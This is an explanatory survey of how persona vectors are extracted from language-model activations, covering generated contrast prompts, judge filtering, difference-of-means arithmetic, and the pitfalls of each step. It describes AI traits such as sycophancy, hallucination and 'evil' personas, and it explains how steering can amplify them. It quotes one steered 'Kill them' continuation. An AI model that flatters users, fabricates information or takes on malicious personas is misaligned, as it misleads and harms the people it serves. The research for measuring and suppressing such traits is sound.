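# Automated extraction of persona vectors from natural-language trait descriptions

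## What is a persona vector, and what does the pipeline automate?

A persona vector is a direction in a language model's internal activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as evil or sycophancy (insincere flattery). Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes text to predict the next word. If the activations lie further along the "evil" direction when the model gives malicious answers than when it gives ordinary ones, researchers can use the direction to measure the trait. They can also try to strengthen or weaken the trait by shifting the activations along that direction. The AI company Anthropic named these directions in August 2025, when it announced an automated pipeline that computes a persona vector from a short written description of a trait.

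In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody has precisely defined what a persona is in a language model, and that researchers use "persona", "trait", "role" and "character" interchangeably. They treat it as a behavioural disposition, defined in practice by a natural-language description and a scoring rubric, so for this method "evil" means whatever its written description covers. In their running example, a user has found a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash and asks what to do, and the evil answer is to keep the cash and return the empty wallet.

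### The residual stream

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a stack of layers communicating through one shared channel. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors up the stack. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it. Omitting a normalisation step, *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) gives the update as h′ = h + Attention(h), followed by h″ = h′ + MLP(h′), where h″ is the input to the next layer. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts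 it into probabilities for the next token.

Layers only add to the residual stream, so an early layer's contribution stays there until a later layer cancels it, and every later layer takes its input from the stream. This makes it a sensible place to look for a trait. It is also an easy place to intervene, because adding a vector is the same operation the layers perform.

The drawback is that everything the model represents about the text has to share the numbers in each token's vector, so there is no reason to expect evil to have a number of its own. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) reports that this vector has 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the two models in Anthropic's announcement. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the dimensions of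 the residual stream by about a hundred to one.

### Concepts as directions

A vector of 3,584 numbers is a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions. A direction in that space specifies how to move the point by changing each number, such as raising the first slightly and lowering the second a lot. The idea that a direction could represent a concept became popular with word embeddings, the vectors that earlier models assigned to single words. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", so this difference seems to represent gender. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks in general represent concepts as directions.

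Researchers dispute how far the linear representation hypothesis holds. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, that every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version is false because language models represent some features differently, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle. The weak version is well supported, but Lee and colleagues object that it is too loose to refute, and that evidence for one concept in one model does not carry over to other concepts or models.

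One of their cases shows how much the choice of concept matters. Researchers trained a small transformer on records of the board game Othello, then tried to recover the board from its activations with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that look for a direction. On the same activations, probes for black against white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. Likewise, someone may describe a persona trait in English that the model doesn't represent as a direction, even if it represents a closely related trait that way.

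### Finding, measuring and adding a direction

The usual way to find a direction is a difference of means. Take a set of responses that show the trait and a set that do not, average the activations over each set, and subtract:

v = (average with the trait) − (average without it)

Averaging smooths out variation between individual responses, and subtracting removes what the two sets share. If both sets answer the same questions, the topic should mostly cancel out. The resulting vector contains the trait plus anything else that differs between the sets. If the evil responses are also more theatrical than the others, the vector will include some theatricality. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) makes this point about contrast data in general, noting that even when a model does represent a concept as a direction, the direction researchers recover from a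 finite sample can include other factors that occur alongside it. Any two sets of responses also have some difference in means, and the subtraction alone can't show whether that difference is meaningful.

To illustrate the remaining operations, suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, averaging (4, 6) over evil responses and (1, 2) over the others. The persona vector would be the difference, (3, 4), which has length 5.

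*Projection* measures how far a new activation lies along the vector. It is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, divided by the vector's length. For the vector (3, 4) and an activation of (2, 1), that gives (2×3 + 1×4)/5 = 2. If the vector captures the trait well, a higher projection means more of the trait.

*Cosine similarity* compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 for (3, 4) and (6, 8), −1 for (3, 4) and (−3, −4), and 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are perpendicular. In a space of thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular. With 3,584 dimensions, the typical cosine between random vectors is under 0.02 in absolute value. A cosine of 0.3 between two persona vectors is therefore much larger than chance would typically produce, while a cosine near 0 is weak evidence of anything. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues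 (2026) computed vectors for both ends of five standard personality dimensions and found strongly negative cosines between opposites, such as outgoing and solitary. They also found a positive cosine between "nervous" and "careless", which nobody had designed as a pair.

*Steering* adds the vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer while the model generates text:

h ← h + αv

The number α is the steering coefficient. A positive α should amplify the trait and a negative one should suppress it. In the toy case, α = 2 moves the activation from (2, 1) to (8, 9). Coefficients are hard to compare between papers because papers scale the vector differently. Moskvoretskii and colleagues first rescale it to the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, so their coefficient is a fraction of a typical activation's length. Feng and colleagues leave the vector at the length the subtraction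 gave it.

A projection that rises with the trait shows that the two are correlated. Showing that the direction has a causal effect on behaviour requires steering, which means changing the activation and looking at what the model then writes.

### Contrast pairs made by hand

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues had already used this arithmetic in 2023, when they introduced activation addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. The method needs only one pair of prompts. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the result back while the model continued a different text. When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, an older model, more than 90% of completions contained wedding words, compared with about 2% without it. The method took little compute, but a person had to think of a pair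 that worked and then tune the layer and the coefficient.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, used more examples and more design. For each concept, they wrote a template that asked the model to consider the amount of that concept in a piece of text, and ran it on a set of typically 5 to 128 texts. They then extracted a direction, mostly with principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which the data vary most. The texts did not always need labels, and the model could sometimes write the texts itself. Some concepts still took substantial work, and the team assembled over 1,200 short scenarios for six basic emotions. They also ran into the contamination problem. A few runs did much worse than the rest, which they attributed to small samples whose texts happened to share a superficial feature.

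The closest predecessor of the persona pipeline is contrastive activation addition, from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023). They argued that activation addition gave noisy vectors because it used a single pair of prompts, and that these vectors did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts. They replaced the pair with hundreds of multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and once by the letter of the other answer. The vector was the average difference in activations at the answer letter. When a user suggested eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 called it a great idea with the sycophancy vector added, and declined to recommend it with the vector subtracted.

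Computing such a vector took under five minutes on one graphics processor. Obtaining the questions was harder. The seven behaviours needed between 290 and 1,000 pairs each, and Panickssery and colleagues could cover most of them only because earlier researchers had published suitable datasets. For hallucination and refusal, they had GPT-4 write new questions, so the process was already partly automated. A large dataset did not guarantee a strong vector. Sycophancy had 1,000 pairs, yet on held-out multiple-choice questions in the 13-billion-parameter model, adding its vector, which should have raised the average probability of the sycophantic answer, lowered it slightly from 0.63 to 0.60.

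### The August 2025 announcement

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) presents research led by participants in the company's Fellows program. Their pipeline takes the name of a trait and a natural-language description of it, and returns a vector. It keeps the subtraction from the earlier work but automates the production of contrasting examples, which used to need a person or a ready-made dataset. The team focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up information), and also tested politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. They used two models with public weights, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Public weights matter because the method must record and alter activations, which a user who sees only a model's text cannot do.

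The announcement also claimed more broadly that, in principle, a definition is enough to extract a vector for any trait. Seven traits are thin support for that, but other groups have since applied the method to many more. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied it to 53 traits. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, ran a similar pipeline on 240, and Geng and colleagues, with modified prompts, obtained vectors for 385 scales such as joyful to miserable. Writing several hundred question pairs by hand for each of 385 scales would have taken far more work. Even with automation, Zeng and colleagues estimate that an exhaustive sweep over layers and coefficients takes around ten GPU-hours per trait, and some of their traits yielded no usable vector.

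The pipeline involves up to three language models. The target model is the one whose activations the researchers record, the generator model writes the materials, and the judge scores responses. The stages run in this order:

1. **Write the prompts.** From the trait description, the generator model produces contrastive system prompts (paired instructions, one asking for the trait and one for its opposite or absence), elicitation questions that are likely to bring the trait out, and a scoring rubric for the judge.
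2. **Generate responses.** The target model answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. In the protocol as Izawa and colleagues restate it, five pairs of system prompts and 20 questions give 200 responses.
3. **Filter.** The judge scores each response from 0 to 100, and the researchers drop those that are incoherent or that do not behave as their instruction asked. A model that refuses to play evil, for example, contributes nothing to the evil average.
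4. **Average and subtract.** The researchers average the residual stream over the tokens of each remaining response, then over each set, and take the difference. This gives one candidate vector per layer.
5. **Choose a layer.** They steer with candidates from different layers and keep the one with the strongest effect on the trait.
6. **Test.** They steer the target model on questions that played no part in the extraction, and the judge scores whether the trait rises or falls with the coefficient.

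## How does a trait description become prompts, questions and a rubric?

The generator model takes the trait's name and a short description and writes the system prompts, questions and scoring rubric that every later stage depends on. A system prompt is text that comes before the conversation and tells the model how to behave, so researchers can change the instruction while keeping the user's question the same. Feng and colleagues, who reused the pipeline for their personality vectors, report five pairs of contrastive system prompts, forty elicitation questions and one rubric. They use twenty of the questions to extract the vector and the other twenty to test it.

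Lu and colleagues published the full request that they sent to a generator for each of their traits. They say they used Anthropic's pipeline, and Jack Lindsey is an author of both papers, so the request is probably close to the original. The generator completes three tasks in a single reply:

1. **Instructions.** It writes five pairs. The positive instruction commands the model to show the trait, and the negative one commands it to avoid the trait and show the opposing behaviour. Each pair should capture a different aspect of the trait.
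2. **Questions.** It writes forty varied questions that could bring the trait out in combination with a positive instruction. No question may ask for the trait outright.
3. **Rubric.** It fills in a fixed template for the judge, restating the trait's description in its own words. The judge reads a question and an answer, then returns a number from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (strongly present), or the word REFUSAL if the model declined to answer.

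The request includes a sample pair of instructions for "impolite". The positive one tells the model not to soften its language, and the negative one tells it to stay polite and respectful "even when expressing your true opinion". Without that phrase, a model could be polite by withholding disagreement, and the vector would then capture candour as well as rudeness.

Lu and colleagues also tell the generator to interpret the trait the same way in all three tasks. This keeps the rubric measuring what the prompts elicit. But an odd description then affects the prompts, the questions and the rubric in the same way, so the pipeline's own tests won't expose it. Feng and colleagues, for example, describe "careless" as "spontaneous, flexible, and less concerned with details", and comfortable with improvisation. A generator working from that description might well write prompts for an easy-going improviser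 rather than for someone who forgets to lock the door, and a judge with the same description would score the improviser highly. The resulting vector could pass every test and still not match what most people mean by carelessness.

A language model can also help write the trait descriptions. Lu and colleagues produced their list of traits and short descriptions by going back and forth with Claude Sonnet 4.

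### Sycophancy, from definition to judge

Moskvoretskii and colleagues published worked examples for sycophancy, adapted for base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been further trained to follow instructions. Because a system prompt is of little use with such a model, they replaced it with a third-person description of a character called Alex, and replaced each question with an unfinished sentence about him. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to make the conversions.

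They define sycophancy as "telling people what they want to hear rather than what is true", and as adjusting one's stated beliefs to suit the listener. In the positive description, Alex has "an almost pathological compulsion to please those around him" and drops any opinion as soon as he senses disagreement. In the negative description, he "prides himself on intellectual honesty", states his views clearly, and changes them if someone persuades him, but not because someone seems annoyed.

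The model receives one of these descriptions, then the start of a situation, and has to write what happens next. In the published extraction question, someone asks Alex whether his friend's new business idea is as brilliant as the friend believes. Alex should endorse the idea whatever its merits after the positive description, and assess it after the negative one.

The judge then reads the situation and the continuation, and scores the continuation for sycophancy. Its prompt leaves out the description of Alex, which would reveal what the model was supposed to write. A separate prompt, the same for every trait, scores coherence from 0 for unintelligible text to 100 for text that makes full sense in context.

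For a chat model, the instructions address the model directly. In *Persona Matters*, a study of steering in automated tutoring and grading, Wu and Henriksson (2026) tell the model to agree with users' opinions even at the expense of factual accuracy. Zeng and colleagues put a sentence naming the persona before the instruction, such as "You are an evil assistant". This sentence is enough to make some models refuse.

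These studies define sycophancy slightly differently. Zeng and colleagues describe it as deferring to the user's views, agreeing regardless of evidence and avoiding honest pushback, while Anthropic defines it as "insincere flattery". A model can defer to the user on every point without flattering them, so a good vector for one definition may not be a good vector for the other.

The choice of prompts can also favour one form of the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted their models' sycophantic continuations by type and found that emotional validation (acknowledging someone's feelings) was rare throughout training. They attribute this partly to the extraction prompts. Their published pair of prompts is consistent with that explanation, since it is mostly about opinions rather than feelings.

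### Why there are five phrasings

The positive description of Alex is rather florid. In it, his words are "a warm, empty echo" of other people's thoughts. If it were the only positive prompt, the vector could also encode some of that style.

Using several phrasings should reduce this. Suppose the difference of means from pair number i is

dᵢ = t + eᵢ

where t is the part that all five pairs share and eᵢ is peculiar to one pair. The average over the five is t plus the average of the eᵢ. If the peculiar parts are unrelated to each other and similar in size, their average is about 1/√5, or 45%, as large as a single one. *ORBIT* (2026), which deals with steering several attributes at once, gives the same reason for using five positive and five negative prompts per trait: it makes the vector less sensitive to any one formulation.

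However, averaging does not remove a quirk that all five pairs share, which is a real risk when one model writes them all from one description in one reply. If every sycophantic instruction also makes the target model more enthusiastic, then enthusiasm becomes part of the vector. Lu and colleagues' rule that each pair should cover a different aspect of the trait probably helps, but if the description is loose enough, the five aspects may have little in common and their average may not correspond to any of them.

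### What the negative prompt decides

The negative prompts determine what the trait is contrasted with, and researchers describe this contrast inconsistently. Anthropic gives the example of "evil vs. non-evil responses". Lu and colleagues require the opposing behaviour. Geng and colleagues say the original method contrasts the trait with a neutral state. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which applies the method to 50 behaviours, allows "opposite or neutral behavior".

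The choice changes the vector. In the two-number example from before, evil responses averaged (4, 6) and ordinary ones (1, 2), which gave a vector of (3, 4). Now suppose that the negative prompts ask for conspicuous saintliness, and that saintly responses average (−3, 2). The vector becomes (7, 4), and its cosine similarity with the old one is 0.92. In general,

evil − good = (evil − ordinary) + (ordinary − good)

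The second bracket contains no evil responses. If the model represents good and evil as two ends of one line, this bracket points the same way as the first and only makes the vector longer. In the example it equals (4, 0), which points in a different direction, so the vector also includes the difference between saintly and ordinary answers.

The opposite of sycophancy isn't obvious. Moskvoretskii and colleagues chose intellectual honesty, and Wu and Henriksson similarly name "candid" as the opposite. It could also be a contrarian who disagrees with everyone, but a contrarian's answers also depend on what the other person thinks, so subtracting them might cancel part of what makes sycophancy a problem.

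A negative prompt can introduce differences other than the absence of the trait, as two published prompts for empathy show. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) presents an interface that predicts a chatbot's personality from its system prompt. Its negative prompt for empathy asks for detachment, "focusing only on facts" and dismissing the person's emotional state. ORBIT's negative prompt also asks for facts, along with data and practical solutions. Because both prompts ask for a focus on facts and not only a lack of warmth, the resulting vectors may partly encode how factual a response is. ORBIT's positive prompt offers some protection against this because it asks for compassion even in practical advice.

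The negative side matters because a negative steering coefficient pushes the model towards it. Wu and Henriksson, for instance, treat subtracting their evil vector as steering towards "good". In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) wanted to edit a persona out of a model's weights, so they also needed to give the edited model another way to respond. They paired each unwanted persona with a desirable counterpart on the same questions, such as hallucinating with being open about uncertainty, and sycophantic with "honest and supportive". Including "supportive" is useful because, if both sets of responses are kind, kindness should mostly cancel, which leaves a direction that is more about honesty.

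Li and colleagues also wrote a card for each persona that lists what does *not* count as expressing it, such as verbosity, directness or merely discussing objectionable conduct. They used the cards to generate prompts and to filter and score responses. This seems safer than hoping that unwanted differences average out. Zeng and colleagues took a smaller step in the same direction by ending each description with a clause, beginning "Low:", that specifies the low end of the trait instead of leaving it to the generator.

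Some personas have no obvious opposite. For 275 roles, such as programmer, Lu and colleagues used a version of the request with positive instructions only.

### Questions that leave room for the trait

A question is only useful if the trait can affect the answer. For example, an evil assistant and a kind one will usually give the same answer to 7 × 8. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) requires prompts to give a behaviour a chance to appear without naming it.

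The questions should not name the trait, because a question that asked for flattery would push responses towards flattery even under the negative prompt, which would shrink the difference between the two sets of responses. It would also spoil the later test, because a high sycophancy score after steering might be due to the question rather than the vector.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues call their questions neutral, which must mean that the questions don't ask for the trait, because they can still be slanted towards it. A sycophantic answer needs a view to agree with, so the business-idea question includes the friend's high opinion of the idea. Zeng and colleagues' sample question goes further and begins "Don't you think social media has made our society more shallow". The sample question for humour has someone ask Alex to explain how a computer works, which doesn't invite jokes. Scores for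 different traits are hard to compare because some sets of questions invite their trait much more strongly than others.

The questions also need to cover varied topics, because the subtraction removes most of the topic itself but not the form the trait takes on that topic. If all twenty questions were about business ideas, the sycophantic responses would be full of predicted profits and the honest ones would not, so the vector would include optimism about business. With twenty different topics, agreement is the main thing the sycophantic responses have in common.

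ORBIT uses the most varied questions, with 1,077 in 20 categories, none specific to any trait. Because all traits share the same questions, differences between two traits' vectors can't come from differences in the questions. But for any particular trait, many of the questions probably give the model little chance to show it.

Using separate questions for extraction and evaluation guards against a vector that works only on the questions it came from. For evil, one of Moskvoretskii and colleagues' extraction questions concerns the neighbour's lost wallet, while in the published evaluation question Alex advises someone who wants to get ahead quickly in their career. If steering makes the career advice malicious, the vector must contain something more general than a willingness to keep someone else's money.

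This is a fairly weak form of holding out, though, because in Feng and colleagues' version both halves come from one list by one generator. If the generator's questions cover only a narrow range of evil behavior, both halves will share that limit. Li and colleagues hold out more. Their generator writes 200 questions per persona, and they set aside 50 for testing before collecting any responses. It also writes ten instruction pairs, five for building the dataset and five with different wording for the final test. Combining each test question with each new pair gives 250 test contexts in which neither the question nor the instruction has appeared before. They needed new wording because they wanted to make a persona hard to bring out with *any* instruction, including ones not used in the editing.

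### How later studies check the questions

A generator asked for forty questions will produce some bad ones. One common kind refers to something that isn't provided, such as "Is this plan any good?" with no plan attached. The target model would then output a clarifying question whether its instructions called for sycophancy or honesty. Zeng and colleagues added rules to prevent such questions. Their traits fall into four domains, and they did not want a domain to look resistant to steering merely because its questions were harder to interpret. The generator had to replace every "this", "that" or "it" with the actual object, sometimes add a sentence of context to vary the length, and check that each question would make sense on its own.

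Geng and colleagues gave the generator instructions and also screened the results. For each of their scales, the generator writes ten scenarios, each two to four sentences long, that should distinguish the scale's two ends, or poles. The trait has to be the main reason two people would respond differently. Scenarios can't open with phrases such as "You feel...", which presuppose a way of engaging with the situation. Neither response may be the easier choice, for instance because it is more ethical, implies greater competence or is what most people would do.

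A judge model then checks whether each scenario separates the poles without mentioning or favouring either. If a scenario fails, the generator writes a replacement with more randomness in its output. The researchers drop the scenario if it still fails after three rounds. Of 414 scales, 402 had enough valid scenarios.

The balance requirement is hard to satisfy for moral traits such as evil. The screening flagged 54 scales on which one pole had an ethical drawback, and it is difficult to see how a scenario could make cruelty and kindness equally acceptable.

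Geng and colleagues also changed the rubric to match their two-sided prompts. Their scale runs from one pole at 0 to the other at 100, with 50 meaning neither. Lu and colleagues' rubric could give both a strikingly honest answer and a bland one a 0 for sycophancy, so the score can't show whether a negative prompt produced the opposite of the trait or only its absence.

Another way to screen questions is to test them with steering. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* requires that steering a behaviour change the judge's score for that behaviour on a set of prompts, and that this change be more than 1.5 times the largest effect of steering one behaviour on the score for another. This should catch questions that look fine but give the model no chance to show the behaviour. However, it selects the prompts on which steering works, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to know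 how well steering works in general.

Karny and colleagues used a smaller generator, Claude Haiku 3.5, to write the usual five pairs of system prompts and forty questions for each of 16 traits. Using a smaller generator seems workable, since Feng and colleagues got usable vectors from one with about a billion parameters. Karny and colleagues chose a judge from a different company to avoid the biases that might arise if Haiku also did the scoring. They used all forty questions for extraction, which with ten system prompts gives 400 responses per trait.

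One of their sample questions describes a close friend who has unexpectedly lost their job, and ends with "How would you support them?" The question is self-contained and doesn't mention empathy, but it presupposes that the model will be supportive, so it would probably fail Geng and colleagues' check for questions that favour one pole.

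## How do the responses become a vector?

With ten system prompts and twenty extraction questions, the target model writes 200 responses. Turning these into a vector requires no training, only scoring, averaging and a subtraction. In pseudocode, with the usual threshold of 50:

```
for each of the 5 instruction pairs:
    for each of the 20 extraction questions:
        for side in (positive, negative):
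            response = target model's answer under that instruction
            trait, coherence = judge's scores for the response
            skip the response if coherence < 50
            skip it if side is positive and trait < 50
            skip it if side is negative and trait >= 50
            for each layer:
                a = average of the residual stream over the response tokens
                add a to set[side, layer]

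for each layer:
    vector[layer] = mean(set[positive, layer]) - mean(set[negative, layer])
```

As a formula, the vector at layer ℓ is

v(ℓ) = (1/|P|) Σ a(i, ℓ) − (1/|N|) Σ a(j, ℓ)

The first sum runs over P, the positive responses that passed the judge, and the second over N, the negative ones. The term a(i, ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, averaged over the tokens of response i. Averaging within each response keeps a 300-token response from counting more than a 20-token one. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and therefore yields 28 candidate vectors, one per layer.

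Recording the activations can be a separate step from writing the responses. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which applies the method to traits such as altruism, feeds each finished response back through the model and records every layer. With this technique, called teacher forcing, the text doesn't have to come from the target model. Lu and colleagues used it to study the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B on role-playing responses that the chat version had written. The two versions gave nearly identical vectors for each role, with cosines above 0.99. That figure probably overstates the similarity, because these role vectors are plain averages with nothing subtracted, so they include everything the responses have in common. After the average role vector was subtracted, the three main axes of variation had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 between the two versions.

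### What the subtraction cancels, and what it keeps

Suppose the residual stream had three numbers and there were only two questions, one about work and one about cooking:

| | Positive instruction | Negative instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work question | (1.8, 3, 4.2) | (0.9, 3, 1.4) |
| Cooking question | (2.2, −1, 3.8) | (1.1, −1, 1.6) |
| Mean | (2, 1, 4) | (1, 1, 1.5) |

The vector is the difference between the two averages, (2, 1, 4) − (1, 1, 1.5) = (1, 0, 2.5). For a single response, the second number depends on the topic and is 3 for work and −1 for cooking. Both sets of responses answer the same questions, so the second number averages 1 in each set and cancels.

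Now suppose the first number tracks evil and the third tracks length, because this model's evil answers tend to be longer. The subtraction treats both differences alike, so the result is mostly a vector for length. Its cosine with the direction for evil alone, (1, 0, 0), is only 0.37. A consistent difference in tone would distort the vector in the same way, and adding more questions wouldn't remove either distortion.

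The pipeline doesn't match the two responses to a prompt in every respect other than the persona, so they can also differ in other ways. *SYNC* (2026), a paper on steering towards several personas, optimistically treats them as differing "only in how they express the persona", so that averaging the differences leaves the persona direction.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran a control that rules out a different worry, that the vector is just noise. They took the responses that had passed the filter, flipped each one's positive or negative label with probability one half, and recomputed the difference. Steering with these shuffled vectors barely raised the trait scores, while the real vectors had effects three to ten times larger. But shuffling the labels also mixes up long and short responses, or theatrical and plain ones, so a vector that partly reflected length would also pass this test.

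Three other papers change the procedure to keep such differences out. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences for each of five personality traits, and the sentences in each pair match in length, topic and structure. This addresses the problem directly, but the pairs have to be written, and they are no longer samples of how the target model behaves when it has the trait.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) keeps the unmatched responses and matches them afterwards, token by token. For each token's activation on the positive side, it finds the most similar activation on the negative side within the same batch and subtracts it. An activation reflects both the token and its context, so if the two tokens are alike, the subtraction should leave mainly the difference in context.

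*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses the strictest control. The model writes a single response under a neutral system prompt, then processes that response twice, once after the positive prompt and once after the negative one. Since the text is identical, its length and tone can't affect the vector. The system prompts still differ in content and length, and the paper notes that the method doesn't show that the model would *act* on the prompt. This seems like a substantial drawback for a persona vector, because a direction that encodes the presence of an instruction to be evil may not be the one that is active when a model behaves badly without one.

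As an alternative to computing the vector by subtraction, *SYNC* trains it, keeping the model's weights fixed and adjusting only the vector according to the probability the model assigns to the responses. This requires a separate training run for each persona. It also doesn't obviously solve the problem, because training can exploit length too if the preferred responses are always longer.

### Why the pipeline needs a filter

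Suppose a fraction p of the positive responses show the trait, with average activation a, while the rest fail to show it, with average r. Let n be the average of the negative responses. Without a filter, the difference of means is

p·a + (1 − p)·r − n = p(a − n) + (1 − p)(r − n)

If the failures look just like the negative responses, r = n and the second term disappears, so the vector is shorter than it should be but points the right way. If the failures are refusals, r − n is the difference between refusing and answering, and the vector contains some refusal. When half of the responses are refusals, this term has as much weight as the trait. The filter is therefore most useful against failures that resemble neither set, including refusals and gibberish.

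Coherence needs its own score because a text can be both evil and nonsensical. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered a model towards evil, one continuation scored 90.9 for evil and 18.8 for coherence. It began with the advice "Kill them" and then digressed into a story about a man just released from prison.

Filtering can also undo some of the cancellation. In the example above, suppose the model refuses to be evil about cooking, so only the work response is kept on the positive side. The vector becomes (1.8, 3, 4.2) − (1, 1, 1.5) = (0.8, 2, 2.7), which includes the topic again. *Persona Vectors in Games* avoids this by keeping or dropping whole pairs. Dropping both cooking responses gives (0.9, 0, 2.8), with no topic in it. The drawback is that every failed positive response also removes a good negative one.

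The rules vary between studies:

| Study | What it keeps |
| --- | --- |
| Wu and Henriksson; Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Responses that reach 50 for both the intended behaviour and coherence |
| *Persona Vectors in Games* | Pairs in which the positive response scores at least 50 and the negative one below 50 |
| Geng and colleagues | Responses near either end of a two-sided scale, at roughly 30 or below and 70 or above, if each end has at least ten |
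| Lu and colleagues | Traits with at least ten pairs whose scores differ by at least 50 |

The share of pairs that pass the filter depends heavily on the prompts. For evil, 72% of Moskvoretskii and colleagues' pairs passed when the prompt described a character, 28% when it was a short story and 14% when it was a dialogue. No vector can be computed if none of the positive responses pass.

Fourteen responses may well be enough. Geng and colleagues generated 150 responses for each end of each trait scale, then recomputed their vectors from smaller selections. They measured how similar every trait's vector was to every other's, and compared this pattern of similarities with the original one. The two patterns still correlated at 0.96 when the vectors came from only the ten most extreme responses at each end, and at 0.98 with much stricter thresholds of 10 and 90. These figures cover the 112 scales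 that had enough responses under every rule, which are presumably the easier ones. Geng and colleagues couldn't test looser thresholds, such as 50, because they had saved activations only for responses that passed their original filter.

### The run on 240 traits

Lu and colleagues applied the method to 240 traits, from "acerbic" to "speculative", on three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They report 2,400 responses each for the positive and negative sides of a trait, or more than a million per model. Five instructions and the study's 240 questions make only 1,200 combinations per side, so either the model answered each combination twice or the 2,400 figure covers both sides.

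Their rule for keeping a trait is also a little unclear. It requires at least ten "system prompt pairs" with a score difference of at least 50, but each trait had only five pairs of system prompts. They probably mean pairs of responses, one from each side, which would make the rule very lenient, since ten pairs are less than 1% of those available. The size of their later analyses suggests that all 240 traits passed on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and 239 on Gemma 2 27B. The models could therefore show nearly every trait at least occasionally, but passing the rule is little evidence of a vector's quality.

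Lu and colleagues use the rule to select traits, and they don't mention removing individual responses before averaging. If they left the failures in, the equation above applies. Traits the models usually refused to show would have vectors with a lot of refusal in them, while traits the models showed only weakly would have shorter vectors in about the right direction.

For their 275 roles, they did filter individual responses. The judge sorted the responses into no role-playing, partial role-playing (the model still calls itself an AI) and full role-playing. Each role could have one vector for partial and one for full role-playing, provided that at least ten responses fell into that category. This gave 377 to 463 vectors out of a possible 550, depending on the model. Roles had no negative prompts, so for the analysis they subtracted the average of all the role vectors instead.

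### Which tokens to average

The residual stream has a separate vector at every token, so the result depends on which tokens the researchers use. Wu and Henriksson computed three versions: the average over the prompt tokens, the average over the response tokens, and the vector at the last prompt token. They used the response average in their experiments, as most work with this pipeline does.

The last prompt token is a reasonable place to measure the activations. The model predicts the first token of its answer from that position, so the effect of the instruction should already be visible there. This also takes much less compute, because nobody has to generate or judge any responses. But without responses, researchers can't filter out the cases where the model would refuse an evil instruction, so those activations would go into the average too. Averaging over the response tokens also measures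 the trait where researchers will later use the vector, since steering changes the activations while the model is writing.

The experimental evidence is weaker than these arguments. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) states that response averages "empirically yield stronger persona signals than prompt-token alternatives", but gives no figures for the comparison.

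*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compares averaging over every response token with averaging over only the first five, middle five or last five, using vectors for human values instead of character traits. All three five-token versions steered the model significantly less well, and in some cases, including with Llama-3.1, they lowered the score that they should have raised. This supports using the whole response over a small part of it, but the comparison didn't include the last prompt token. An average over five tokens is also noisier than one over hundreds, so the weaker steering may be due to the number of tokens and not their position.

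The same study compared the difference of means with linear probes trained to tell the two sets of activations apart. The probes were very accurate, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.95, but their directions steered the model less well than the difference of means did. A classifier can use any feature that separates the two sets, even one that has no effect on what the model writes. This is a reason to prefer the simpler difference of means, at least for steering.

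### How reliable is the judge?

Nearly all of these studies use the same judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. If it consistently misjudges some trait, most of the literature will contain the same error.

In the most informative check, Geng and colleagues had four people read 100 responses from ten trait scales without seeing the original instruction. The annotators decided which end of the scale each response expressed, or marked it "hard to tell". They agreed with each other on 76% of responses, and the judge agreed with them on 73%, so the judge does about as well as another person would, though people don't agree all that well. Among the responses that the filter kept, the annotators' most common verdict was the intended end for 79%, "hard to tell" for 15%, and the opposite end for 6%. The filter also kept 37% of the responses in which the annotators hadn't seen the intended trait.

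How much this matters depends on the kind of error. If the same percentages hold at both ends, the mistakes are otherwise random, and the ambiguous responses lie halfway between the two ends, then the ambiguous responses cancel. The vector points in the same direction as it would with a perfect judge, but is 0.79 − 0.06 = 0.73 times as long. Systematic errors are worse because they can change the direction. For example, if the judge scores blunt responses as evil, the filter will keep them on the positive side and remove them from the negative side, which tilts the vector towards bluntness.

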